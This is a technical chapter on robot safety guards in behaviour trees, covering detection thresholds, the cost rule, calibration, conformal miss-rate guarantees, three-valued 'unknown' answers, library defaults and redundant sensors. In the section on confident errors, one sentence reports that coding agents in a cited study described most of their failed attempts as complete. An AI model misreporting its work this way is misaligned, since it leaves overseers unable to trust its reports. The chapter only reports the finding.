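A designer can change how often a guard misses hazards by moving the threshold that turns the detector's score into yes or no, without retraining the detector. Lowering the threshold for PersonInZone? reduces missed workers but causes more needless stops. The usual value of 0.5 makes sense only if both errors are equally bad.

### Trading misses for false alarms

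Suppose the designer tests the person detector on ten scenes with a worker in the zone and ten without, and sorts the scores (the figures are made up):

```
Worker in zone   0.06  0.22  0.41  0.62  0.76  0.83  0.88  0.91  0.94  0.97
Zone empty       0.01  0.01  0.02  0.03  0.05  0.08  0.12  0.18  0.34  0.55
```

PersonInZone? returns SUCCESS if the score is at or above the threshold, so these scores give:

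| Threshold | Workers missed (of 10) | False alarms (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 detects two more workers and adds one false alarm. Lowering it enough to detect the last worker adds four more false alarms. No threshold avoids both missed workers and false alarms, because some empty scenes score higher than some scenes with a worker. Using two thresholds and giving no answer for scores between them doesn't remove this overlap.

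*EVEREST* (2026) reports results for a model that forecasts strong solar flares, which are rare. At a threshold of 0.46, the model missed 12 of 104 time windows with a flare and raised 45 false alarms in more than 71,000 windows without one. At 0.24, it missed none and raised 115 false alarms. Even with no misses in 104 windows, the true miss rate could be almost 3 per cent, or higher if several windows belong to the same flare.

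### The cost rule

To choose between these thresholds, the designer has to compare the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a worker is in the zone. Driving on has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false alarm. Stopping is at least as good when

(1 − *p*) × *C*_false alarm ≤ *p* × *C*_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *C*_false alarm / (*C*_false alarm + *C*_miss).

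If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. It is 0.5 only if the two errors are equally bad.

Elkan (2001) derives a more general form of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use a threshold of 0.5 because they are designed to maximize accuracy. The widely used Python library scikit-learn still defaults to 0.5, although its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls that default "most likely not optimal" for a task with unequal costs.

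The consequences of an error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the transaction. A loaded robot at full speed can do more harm than an empty one moving slowly, so its guard should have a lower threshold.

A tree with several guards may need several thresholds. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, used 0.5 for "on" and 0.3 for relations such as "left of" in simulated tabletop scenes. Using these instead of one fixed threshold raised their F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 0.28 to 0.68. But F1 doesn't account for how serious each error is, so the threshold with the best F1 may be wrong for a safety guard.

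A threshold of 0.001 can be strict enough that the robot needs evidence of an empty zone before it may drive. If workers enter the warehouse zone five times an hour and stay for 3 seconds each time, somebody is there 0.4 per cent of the time. The probability that the zone is occupied is therefore four times the threshold before the camera takes a picture. The robot may drive only if the picture provides enough evidence to cut that probability to a quarter. A hazard guard that follows the cost rule would then behave much like a ZoneClear? guard that requires positive evidence.

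### From a score to a probability

The rule applies to the probability that a worker is present, which may differ greatly from the detector's score. Suppose half of the training pictures showed a person, and the scores are well calibrated for that mixture. Workers are much rarer in the warehouse, so the same score corresponds to a lower probability there.

Elkan gives a formula for this correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*. The odds of a person were 1 in the training pictures and are about 0.0042 in the warehouse, so the designer multiplies the odds for each score by 0.0042. For the crouching worker with a score of 0.41, this gives

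0.41/0.59 × 0.0042 ≈ 0.0029,

or a probability of about 0.3 per cent. That is almost three times the cost threshold, so the robot should stop. Working backwards, a probability of 0.001 corresponds to a score of about 0.19. The designer could therefore keep the original scores and set the threshold at 0.19.

This correction assumes that only the proportion of people has changed. It doesn't allow for dimmer light or unfamiliar clothing, and it fails if the scores were badly calibrated to begin with.

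### Poor calibration at low probabilities

Developers often measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group a network's answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that confidence means the probability the network gives to the class it chose, and that most of a well-trained network's answers fall in the highest bins.

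A detector that gives "person" a probability of 0.001 is 99.9 per cent confident in "no person". With ten equal-width confidence bins, this answer goes into the same bin as one with a 9 per cent chance of a person. The robot should stop in the second case, but an average over the bin can't show whether the detector distinguishes the two.

Checking a probability as low as 0.001 directly takes a lot of data. If the detector gives "person" a probability of 0.001 or less in 3,000 independent pictures and none of them shows a person, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that people appear in less than about 0.1 per cent of such pictures.

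Vision-language models can be far less reliable than this. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6 per cent of its answers were right. According to the paper, its method of computing confidence for short answers may partly explain this. If a guard gave almost the same confidence for every picture, no threshold could separate workers from empty floor.

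A moderate average calibration error can also hide a large error for one of the two answers. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested a similar model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on yes-or-no questions about whether two people with maps had reached a shared understanding. When the model received one or both maps, its overall calibration error was below 0.19, but the error was 0.06 to 0.09 when the correct answer was yes and 0.40 to 0.52 when it was no. A model that leans towards yes in this way would raise false alarms in a PersonInZone? guard and miss people in a ZoneClear? guard.

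Asking the model to state its confidence gives values that are too coarse. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, on which one step is 100 times the cost threshold. In a review of 1,000 answers, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that most confident errors came from the model misperceiving the image or describing things that were not there. A model can therefore misread an image without reporting low confidence.

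Most of these results come from small open models. The largest current models may do better, but size alone may not be enough. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun and Ben Abacha, 2026) reports overconfidence on medical images across several model families, and neither larger models nor different prompts resolved it.

### What recalibration changes

*Recalibration* replaces each score with a better estimate of the probability, using labelled pictures held out from training. The simplest method, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw output by a number *T* before converting it to a probability. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.0005 becomes 0.022, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. The robot would now stop for a picture whose original score was half the cost threshold. *Platt scaling* also allows a shift in the raw output, so it can correct scores that are too high or too low overall.

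*Isotonic regression* maps scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases as the score rises. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that this is more flexible but more likely to overfit a small set of examples. Overfitting at the lowest scores is dangerous for a safety guard. If none of the workers in the calibration pictures scored below 0.05, the method gives every score below 0.05 a probability of zero. The robot would then drive whenever the score was that low, even if the probability was zero only because there were too few examples.

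In *When to Act* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, isotonic regression cut the calibration error tenfold to 0.039, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.071. Accuracy did not change. Even after isotonic regression, the average error was still 39 times the size of a 0.001 threshold.

A further problem is that object detectors score the objects they find, not the probability that a region is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) recalibrated two detectors to estimate that probability. Platt scaling reduced the error from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one size, but the error returned to about its original level for regions of other sizes. A designer who enlarged the warehouse zone would therefore have to recalibrate the guard.

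Recalibration with any of these methods also cannot reverse the order when an empty scene scores higher than a missed worker. Byun and Ben Abacha found that recalibration lowered the calibration error but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding a second source of information, a check for things the model had made up, improved both.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that recalibrating the scores and then applying the cost threshold gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. If the true probability never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold on the original scores works just as well, as with the 0.19 threshold in the warehouse.

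But one score can cover different situations. Suppose pictures that score 0.10 have, on average, a 0.08 per cent chance of containing a worker, just below the cost threshold. Three-quarters of these pictures come from bright aisles, where the chance is 0.01 per cent, and the rest come from dim aisles, where it is 0.29 per cent. The robot should stop in the dim aisles, but a guard that uses only the score would let it drive in both. Perez-Lebel and colleagues address this by estimating the probability separately for different kinds of input.

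They also tested six language models on 14 hate-speech datasets and found that calibration error poorly predicted how much recalibration would improve decisions. A guard with badly calibrated scores can still make the right decisions if its threshold is well placed.

### A threshold from examples of hazards

*Conformal calibration* finds such a threshold directly from examples of hazards, without needing accurate probabilities. The designer first chooses a limit ε on the miss rate, such as 5 per cent, and then proceeds as follows:

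1. Record *N* separate encounters in which a worker is in the zone, and take one score from each. This could be the highest score while the robot still has room to brake.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate *k* = ε(*N* + 1) and round it down to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, and stop the robot for any score at or above it.

With 99 encounters and a limit of 5 per cent, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new encounter is comparable to the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The guard misses the worker only if the new score falls in one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

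The ten workers at the start of this section would be too few for that limit, because *k* would round down to zero. With no threshold to choose, the robot would have to stop every time. For the same ten workers, a limit of 20 per cent gives *k* = 2 and a threshold of 0.22. A limit of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 encounters, or about 200 hours of recording at five encounters an hour. Extra pictures of the same worker would not shorten the recording time.

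The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but the robot may then stop constantly. Suppose the detector fails to recognize 2 per cent of workers and scores them zero. About 20 of 999 encounters would then score zero. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the threshold would be zero, and every picture would trigger a stop.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to object detectors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that many guarantees for detectors concern the size of the boxes around detected objects. Enlarging a box cannot help if the detector has not found the object, so a guarantee against misses usually requires calibrating the confidence threshold.

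Training can reduce false alarms at a given limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained a tumour-outlining network to account for the later calibration. At the same limits on missed tumour tissue, its false positive rate was 23 to 42 per cent lower on average.

### Driver warnings and robot grasps

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced this type of guarantee for robot warning systems. The first test was a system that warns a driver when another vehicle is about to get too close. An existing model predicted where the vehicles would go, and the predicted distance between them served as the score. The researchers took only one trajectory from each driving scene so that the examples would be separate.

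With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from the nuScenes driving dataset, the miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit and the false alarm rate was well below 1 per cent. A guard that checks the zone ten times a second would need a false alarm rate far below 1 per cent.

The second test used simulated grasps. A network estimated the probability that a robot would pick up an object successfully, and the system raised an alarm if the estimate was too low. Luo and colleagues also replaced the network's estimates with random numbers:

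| Score | Limit on misses | Failed grasps without an alarm | Successful grasps with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's estimate | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Network's estimate | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Random numbers | Various | Within the limit | 90–95% |

The random numbers met the limit only because the system raised an alarm almost every time. A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good unless the developer also reports false alarms.

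The threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, so the designer can collect more of them than normal operation would produce. In the warehouse, staff could stage encounters, as long as the workers look and behave as they would in real ones.

### Learning from flights that a person stopped

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) derives its score from human feedback instead of using a ready-made one. A person watches a drone's flights and stops each one that starts to look unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at that moment and later raises an alarm if a new state is close enough to a stored one. To decide what counts as close enough, it measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour, sorts the distances and chooses a cut-off by the same ranking argument.

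In one simulation, the drone flew among obstacles that its planner had no information about and crashed in 52 per cent of flights. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 25 crashes, tested it on 500 flights, and repeated this 20 times. In a second simulation, a neural network steered the drone through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45, and each test used 30 of the stopped flights for calibration. In both simulations, the average miss rate was at or below the chosen limit.

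The false alarm rate depended on how the system measured similarity. Comparing new states with both safe flights and crashes gave fewer false alarms than comparing them with either alone. For the camera images, simple statistical summaries worked better than a neural network trained on the small dataset.

The limit in this study is on the miss rate per flight, which is the kind of rate a guard needs. A flight counts as a miss only if it becomes unsafe without any alarm, so an alarm at the last moment still counts as a success. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure as the unsafe one. In the warehouse, that would be the last point where the robot could brake in time.

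### An average, not a promise for each site

The 5 per cent limit is an average over all the sets of hazards the designer might have recorded. One set of 99 encounters may contain unusually few difficult cases, which makes the threshold too high. If the encounters are independent, the true miss rate will be between about 2 and 9 per cent in nine out of ten calibrations.

Luo and colleagues report that the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 between repeated driving tests with a limit of 6 per cent, which they call very low. That is a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points, although some of it may come from small test sets. They also acknowledge that the average miss rate is less reassuring for a company with many vehicles than for one driver, because failures may occur together.

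A designer can ask for more certainty. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method that chooses the threshold from the sorted scores so that the error rate stays below the limit with high probability. This takes about three times as many examples:

| Limit on misses | Hazards needed for an average guarantee | Hazards needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
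| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, with the threshold at the lowest recorded score. More examples allow a higher threshold and so fewer false alarms.

### Rare hazards and new conditions

A guard can meet a 5 per cent miss-rate limit while missing every crouching worker, if crouching workers make up no more than 5 per cent of encounters. Luo and colleagues name guarantees for specific conditions, such as rain, as a goal for future work.

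The designer could calibrate each group separately, for example by recording 99 encounters in bright aisles and 99 in dim ones and setting a threshold for each. This works for lighting, which the robot can measure, but not for crouching, because the guard would have to recognize the worker before it could choose the right threshold. For groups like this, the designer can calculate a threshold for each and use the lowest one everywhere, though this causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues similarly propose that when two people disagree about what is unsafe, the guard should raise an alarm if either person's examples justify one.

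The guarantee also fails if new hazards differ from the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues calibrated an alarm on drone flights that all started in one half of a room. The miss rate rose well above the 5 per cent limit as more test flights started in the other half, where the drone met different obstacles. When a quarter of the calibration flights started there, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent, regardless of how the test flights were split between the two halves. The designer therefore needs examples of each type of hazard, but their proportions matter less. If a tenth of new encounters involved a type of hazard missing from the recordings, and the guard missed all of them, a 5 per cent miss rate would rise to 14.5 per cent.

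Recalibrating with new examples can restore the guarantee after such a change, and Luo and colleagues argue that this is practical because about 50 unsafe examples are often enough, but somebody still has to notice the change first. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) partly addresses this by adjusting the temperature for each picture according to how unusual it looks, though a worker in grey overalls on a concrete floor may not look unusual.

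### When the robot changes its behavior

A new control policy can invalidate the threshold even if the building and the detector stay the same. When Feldman and colleagues made their drone's planner avoid the alarm region at all times, the crash rate fell from 52 per cent of flights to 32 per cent. The drone now flew different routes, and its crashes clustered at the corners of obstacles, which the region did not cover.

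A second design worked better, reducing crashes to 14 per cent. The drone kept its original planner until the planned route entered the alarm region, then switched to a backup that steered towards a previously recorded safe flight. Until the alarm, the drone behaved as it had during calibration, so the threshold still applied.

The warehouse tree has the same structure, because Stop interrupts Deliver without changing how Deliver chooses its route. The threshold would lose its guarantee if reinforcement learning then taught the robot to prefer the dim aisle. The designer would have to record new encounters with the retrained robot and recalibrate the threshold after every round of training. Feldman and colleagues suggest that reweighting the old examples might avoid collecting new data each time, but they leave this to future work.

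## What the guard does when the detector is unsure or silent

A guard with a single threshold has to treat weak evidence as either yes or no. A designer can add a third answer, "unknown", and decide what the robot does in response. The guard also needs a rule for when the detector sends nothing, because a condition node must still return a status.

### Two thresholds and three answers

Suppose the warehouse robot can also drive slowly. As before, a needless stop costs 1 and a miss at full speed costs 1,000. Driving slowly costs 0.4 in lost time and cuts the harm of a miss to a tenth (both figures are invented). If *p* is the probability that a worker is in the zone, the expected costs are:

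```
Full speed    1,000p
Slow          100p + 0.4
Stop          1 − p
```

Driving slowly is cheapest when *p* is between about 0.0004 and 0.006. After the correction for how rarely workers enter the zone, these probabilities correspond to scores of about 0.10 and 0.60. The guard therefore answers "clear" below 0.10, "hazard" at 0.60 or above, and "unknown" in between. On the 20 test scenes from the previous section, this gives:

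| Guard's answer | Worker in zone (10 scenes) | Zone empty (10 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 6 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4 |
| Hazard | 7 | 0 |

With a single threshold of 0.50, the guard missed three workers. With two thresholds, it calls the zone clear for only one of them, who scored 0.06. It returns "unknown" for the other two, including the crouching worker, who scored 0.41. If the robot drove on at full speed after "unknown", the guard would still fail to slow it for any of the three.

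### A tree that slows, looks again and stops

The designer can express three answers with two condition nodes. PersonInZone? returns SUCCESS for scores of 0.60 or more, and ZoneClear? returns SUCCESS for scores below 0.10. If both return FAILURE, the answer is unknown. The tree needs both nodes, because an inverted PersonInZone? in place of ZoneClear? would return SUCCESS for "unknown" and let the robot drive.

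The alternative is to store one value on the blackboard, `zone`, which can be "hazard", "clear" or "unknown". This rules out contradictory values, and the software can also store how long the zone has been unknown. The tree can then respond in stages:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── ZoneClear?          (condition)
│   └── Deliver             (action)
├── Sequence
│   ├── UnknownUnder2s?     (condition)
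│   └── DriveSlowly         (action)
├── Sequence
│   ├── UnknownUnder10s?    (condition)
│   └── LookAgain           (action)
└── Stop                    (action)
```

For the first two seconds of "unknown", the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second. It then halts and looks again, raising its camera or turning to see behind the pallet. If the zone is still unknown after ten seconds, the fallback reaches Stop. A "hazard" value makes all three conditions return FAILURE, so the robot stops at once.

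Slowing down first is only slightly less safe than stopping immediately. The robot brakes at the same rate in both cases, and it needs 1.2 seconds to slow from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second. If a worker is found to be there after two seconds, the robot stops about 25 centimetres further on than if it had begun a full stop immediately.

The camera has to move because a second picture from the same place would probably repeat the error.

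### Defaults for missing, old and weak evidence

As with weak evidence, the conservative default for "unknown" is SUCCESS in a hazard guard and FAILURE in a clearance guard. The guard can apply this rule only if the software recognizes that the answer is unknown:

| Situation | What a simple guard reads | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| No message yet | The variable's initial value, often "false" | An initial value of "unknown" |
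| Old message | The last value | The time of the picture and an age limit |
| Crashed detector | The last value, indefinitely | The same age limit, checked outside the detector |
| Low confidence | "No person" | A second threshold |

A crashed program can't write "unknown" to the blackboard, so the guard has to check how old the latest result is. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and each result takes 0.06 seconds to reach the blackboard, the latest result normally comes from a picture 0.06 to 0.16 seconds old. An age limit of 0.3 seconds would tolerate one lost picture, but the robot would travel up to 45 centimetres on an old result before the guard reacted.

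ROS 2 has a related setting called a deadline, which the robotics course notes ENPM605 (2026) define as the maximum allowed gap between consecutive messages. A deadline can reveal a crashed detector, but not a frozen camera if the detector keeps sending new messages about the same old picture, so the guard still has to check the picture's age.

A designer can build the default from ordinary two-valued nodes. For a hazard guard, the subtree is:

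```
Fallback
├── Invert
│   └── ResultIsRecent?     (condition)
└── PersonInZone?           (condition)
```

A guard that detects people returns SUCCESS if the detector's result is too old or reports a person. A clearance guard, built as a sequence of ResultIsRecent? and ZoneClear?, returns SUCCESS only if the result is recent and reports a clear zone. In both guards, ResultIsRecent? must return FAILURE when no result exists.

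### What common libraries return before data arrive

Nav2, the navigation software of ROS 2, includes a hazard guard called IsBatteryLow, which returns SUCCESS when the charge or voltage is at or below a set minimum. Its source file, *is_battery_low_condition.cpp*, sets the variable `is_battery_low_` to false at the start and changes it only when a battery message arrives. This default is not protective, because the guard returns FAILURE before the first message, as it would for a full battery.

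The node also keeps the last value without checking its age. If the battery monitor crashes while the charge is high, IsBatteryLow keeps returning FAILURE as the battery drains. The file is from Nav2's Kilted release, and the development version has the same two-way test.

py_trees, a Python library, has a node that compares a blackboard variable with an expected value. According to ROS's *py_trees.behaviours module*, the node always returns SUCCESS or FAILURE immediately, and it returns FAILURE if the variable does not exist yet. That is protective for a test of `zone_clear = true` but not for a test of `person_in_zone = true`. The library also offers versions that wait for the variable. A waiting node placed before the rest of the tree would keep the robot from setting off without data, but it would not notice if the data later became old.

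BehaviorTree.CPP takes a slightly different approach, with a node that runs its child only if a blackboard value matches. In an early release that ROS documents, the node returns FAILURE if the blackboard has no such value. In version 3, FAILURE is still the default, but ROS describes a setting, `return_on_mismatch`, that lets the designer choose another status. (The library has since moved to version 4.)

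The `return_on_mismatch` setting can't fully repair a hazard guard. Suppose the node runs Stop if `person_in_zone` is true. If the designer sets `return_on_mismatch` to SUCCESS, the robot won't start delivering when the value is missing, but it also won't start when the value is false, because the node returns the same status in both cases. The designer needs a separate check that the value exists.

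AutoAPMS, a framework that uses BehaviorTree.CPP's node types, has a node that listens for ROS messages and returns FAILURE until one arrives, unless the programmer overrides this.

| Node | Status before any data | As a hazard guard | As a clearance guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nav2: IsBatteryLow | FAILURE | Not protective | Not its purpose |
| py_trees: blackboard value check | FAILURE | Not protective | Protective |
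| BehaviorTree.CPP 3: blackboard check | FAILURE, adjustable | Not protective | Protective |
| AutoAPMS: message listener | FAILURE, adjustable | Not protective | Protective |

All four return FAILURE, so a designer who relies on the defaults should write safety checks as clearance guards, such as BatteryOK? and ZoneClear?.

The result of a check can also depend on how a message encodes a missing measurement. ROS's *BatteryStatus*, a message format for the PX4 drone autopilot, uses 0 for an invalid voltage. A test for "voltage at or below 14" would treat that as a low battery, which is protective. If the format used NaN ("not a number") instead, the comparison would be false, and the test would not report a low battery.

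### Belief behavior trees

In the standard tree above, the designer decides in advance when the robot should look again. In the belief behavior trees of Safronov and colleagues, a planner decides this. A condition in these trees can be true, false or unknown, and it returns RUNNING when it is unknown.

An ordinary fallback would stop at RUNNING, so Safronov and colleagues use another inner node, the *skipper*. It moves to its next child only if the current child returns RUNNING. If the child returns SUCCESS or FAILURE, the skipper returns the same result. When a skipper's first child is a condition and its second is an action that observes the scene, the robot observes the scene only if the condition is unknown.

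The planner starts from a goal and a required probability of success. It finds the condition most likely to block the goal. If that condition is false, the planner inserts an action to change the world. If it is unknown, the planner inserts an action to observe it. The planner calculates the probability of success by simulating the tree on a *belief state*, a list of possible situations with a probability for each.

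In the paper's example, a robot has to find a soda can with a probability of at least 0.9. It doesn't know whether the can is in view, so the planner inserts a detection action. Detection requires good light, so the planner also inserts an action that turns on the lamp. The probability of success is then 0.5. Adding a search of the possible locations raises it to 0.875, and a second search raises it to about 0.97, which meets the goal. A real robot running the tree turned on the light and found the can on the second table.

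This method handles missing information well, but its example doesn't include detection errors. Detection turns "unknown" into true or false, and the model has no case in which the robot detects a can that isn't there or overlooks one that is. The designer also has to supply the probabilities.

The inserted actions are *latched*: once an action finishes, it keeps returning its last status instead of running again. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tree less reactive. Latching is less of a problem when the object is a soda can, which usually stays where it is. A latched "zone clear" would be as dangerous as a warehouse tree with memory, because the guard could keep returning it after the zone was no longer clear.

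Standard behavior trees still have no built-in way to handle missing information. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies and lists partial observability and incomplete information among the weaknesses of classical behavior trees. Some extensions with "uncertainty" in their name address a different problem. *Towards Adaptable and Uncertainty-aware Behavior Trees* (2025) lets engineers add driving modes to a Mars rover during its mission, for terrain that nobody foresaw. The conditions that choose between modes, such as OnDust and OnRocks, still have only two possible values, and the example assumes that the rover recognizes the terrain.

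### Blind, skeptical and verifying agents

*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) compares three ways of acting on unreliable perception. In each simulation, 50 agents moved among 150 pieces of food and 20 stationary predators for up to 750 steps. An agent died if it touched a predator or ran out of energy. Each agent received a label, "food" or "predator", that was sometimes wrong, along with a noisy measurement, and combined the two into a probability.

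The blind agents acted on whichever answer was more likely. The skeptical agents acted only if one answer had a probability above 0.65. When no answer exceeded that level, the verifying agents used time and energy to make a more accurate observation and then applied the skeptical rule.

When at most 10 per cent of labels were wrong, all three types survived for about 700 steps. Blind agents survived for about 650 steps at 20 per cent and 200 at 50 per cent. The other two types' survival fell more gradually, and the verifying agents lived longest at every noise level. They starved more often than the others because observing used energy, but they ate more on average because they lived longer.

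Szczecina also tested a harsher setting, in which predators looked like food at 1.5 times the nominal noise level. At the highest noise level, the skeptical agents did about as badly as the blind ones. Abstaining was no longer enough, but a better observation still helped.

The paper describes what the skeptical agents do when they abstain as avoidance or inaction in one place and as a step in a random direction in another. A random step can lead towards a predator, so it would not be a conservative default.

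Looking again gave better results, but the simulation is designed to make a second observation more reliable than the first, and this may not hold for a warehouse camera.

### Robot judges that can answer "uncertain"

Several recent robot systems allow their vision-language models a third answer besides yes and no. In *ProactiveVLA* (2026), the prompt for the model that checks a finished task requires the answer "uncertain" if something blocks the view, the target can't be identified, or the picture shows the robot touching an object without any visible change. The overall verdict is "failed" if any part of the task failed, "passed" if every part passed, and "uncertain" otherwise. A warehouse guard could combine its verdicts on patches of floor by the same rule, so that a single hidden patch would prevent a "clear" answer.

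*Know Your Body* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a robot that learns from the effects of its own movements. If the robot can't see the outcome, the system records "unknown" instead of "no effect". It can then choose a movement or observation that would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *FEIJOA*, tested how much a separate judge helps. A language model controls a Spot robot with an arm, and after each visually checked skill, a second model compares pictures from before and after. It answers "success", "failure" or "uncertain" with a reason, and the first model decides what to do next. The researchers replayed 20 failed attempts to place an object or wipe a surface and counted how often the controlling model marked the failed step as done:

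| What the controlling model received | Failures it marked as done |
|---|---|
| Status text only | 9 of 20 |
| Status text and both pictures | 6 of 20 |
| Status text, both pictures and the judge's verdict | 2 of 20 |

The judge's miss rate may be higher than the last row suggests. Agarwal and colleagues found the 20 failures by checking the cases the judge had labelled as failures, so the test left out any failure the judge had missed. The test also doesn't show how often the judge answered "uncertain".

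Letting the guard answer "unsure" doesn't protect anyone if the robot eventually ignores that answer. *Verify2Act* (2026) checks a robot arm's plans by predicting their results, and allows at most two new plans if the first fails the check. If the last plan also fails, the robot carries it out anyway. This is tolerable for moving small blocks on a table, but a warehouse robot following the same rule would drive on after looking twice and still not seeing the floor. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) instead lets the robot ask its user what they meant or request further training.

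### When stopping is costly or dangerous

The conservative default makes the robot less available. In the 20 test scenes, the guard returned "unknown" for four of the ten empty zones. If the robot had to cover 40 per cent of its route at 0.3 metres per second, a three-minute delivery would take almost eight minutes.

Staff who wait for such a robot have a reason to widen the "clear" range, lengthen the age limit or switch the guard off. A designer can reduce this pressure by making the first response mild, as the slow branch does, and by recording the cause of each stop, since a dirty lens and an overly strict threshold need different fixes.

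In some states, stopping is a hazard. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and one that hovers until its detector recovers may run out of battery. One practitioner surveyed by Rostamnia and colleagues gave the example of a robot with a low battery that can't get back to its charger and has to lie down before it loses power, because "collapsing is not acceptable". Another said that factories typically shut a robot down and restart it when something changes, which works only where a robot without power is safe.

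The protective action therefore has to depend on the robot's state. A drone might hover for ten seconds and then land, with a second guard to check the landing site. A vehicle on a railway crossing should usually leave the tracks before it stops. The designer can avoid part of this problem by placing a clearance guard before the crossing that lets the vehicle enter only if the whole crossing and the space beyond it are clear. If the answer is "unknown" before the vehicle enters, it can wait safely, but if the answer becomes "unknown" once it is on the tracks, it should continue slowly to the other side.

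### Confident errors and coverage

Abstention helps only when the detector's score reflects its uncertainty. The detector gave the worker a score of 0.06, which was below the lower threshold, so the guard returned "clear" and the robot drove at full speed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* warns of the same problem in a model that chooses between a robot's possible actions. If the model confidently picks the wrong description of what will happen, the robot may do something unsafe. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested reported most of their failed attempts as complete, so a rule that triggers a second check only after an "uncertain" answer would not have caught those errors.

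Lowering the lower threshold turns some of these errors into abstentions. To measure the effect, the designer needs two figures. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the guard gives a definite answer, and *conditional error* is the share of those answers that are wrong. For the 20 scenes, they are:

| Thresholds | Coverage | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 only | 20 of 20 (100%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
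| 0.10 and 0.60 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| 0.05 and 0.60 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |

With the threshold lowered to 0.05, the guard no longer returns "clear" for any of the ten workers, but it returns "clear" for only four of the ten empty zones. It would still return "clear" for a worker whose grey overalls led to a score of 0.01.

A guard can achieve a low conditional error by answering only in the easiest cases, or full coverage by guessing in the hardest, so neither figure is enough alone. Even together, they can mislead if the developer calculates them over all pictures, because nearly all of them show an empty zone. The developer should therefore report both figures separately for encounters with a worker and for empty zones, along with the share of all worker encounters in which the guard wrongly answered "clear".

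## Redundant checks and independent sensors

A second detector can catch workers the first misses. How much it helps depends on the rule that combines their outputs and on how often both miss the same worker.

### Either alarm, or both permissions

Suppose the warehouse robot carries a laser scanner as well as a camera. A hazard guard should then return SUCCESS if either detector reports a hazard (OR). A clearance guard should return SUCCESS only if both report a clear zone (AND). Ordinary nodes are enough for this, because a fallback over two conditions computes OR and a sequence computes AND:

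```
Hazard guard                     Clearance guard

Fallback                         Fallback
├── Sequence                     ├── Sequence
│   ├── Fallback                 │   ├── ImageClear?
│   │   ├── PersonInImage?       │   ├── ScanClear?
│   │   └── ObjectInScan?        │   └── Deliver
│   └── Stop                     └── Stop
└── Deliver
```

In both trees, the robot drives towards a worker only if both detectors miss. If the designer mixed up the rules and made the hazard guard wait for both alarms, the guard would miss whenever either detector did. Two independent detectors that each miss 5 per cent of encounters would then miss almost 10 per cent together, which is worse than using one alone.

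With the right rule, let each detector miss a share *m* of encounters, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same workers. The probability that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the probability of two independent misses, and the second is the excess that comes from shared causes. For *m* = 5 per cent:

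| Correlation *ρ* | Both detectors miss | Reduction compared with one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 20-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 3-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 5% | none |

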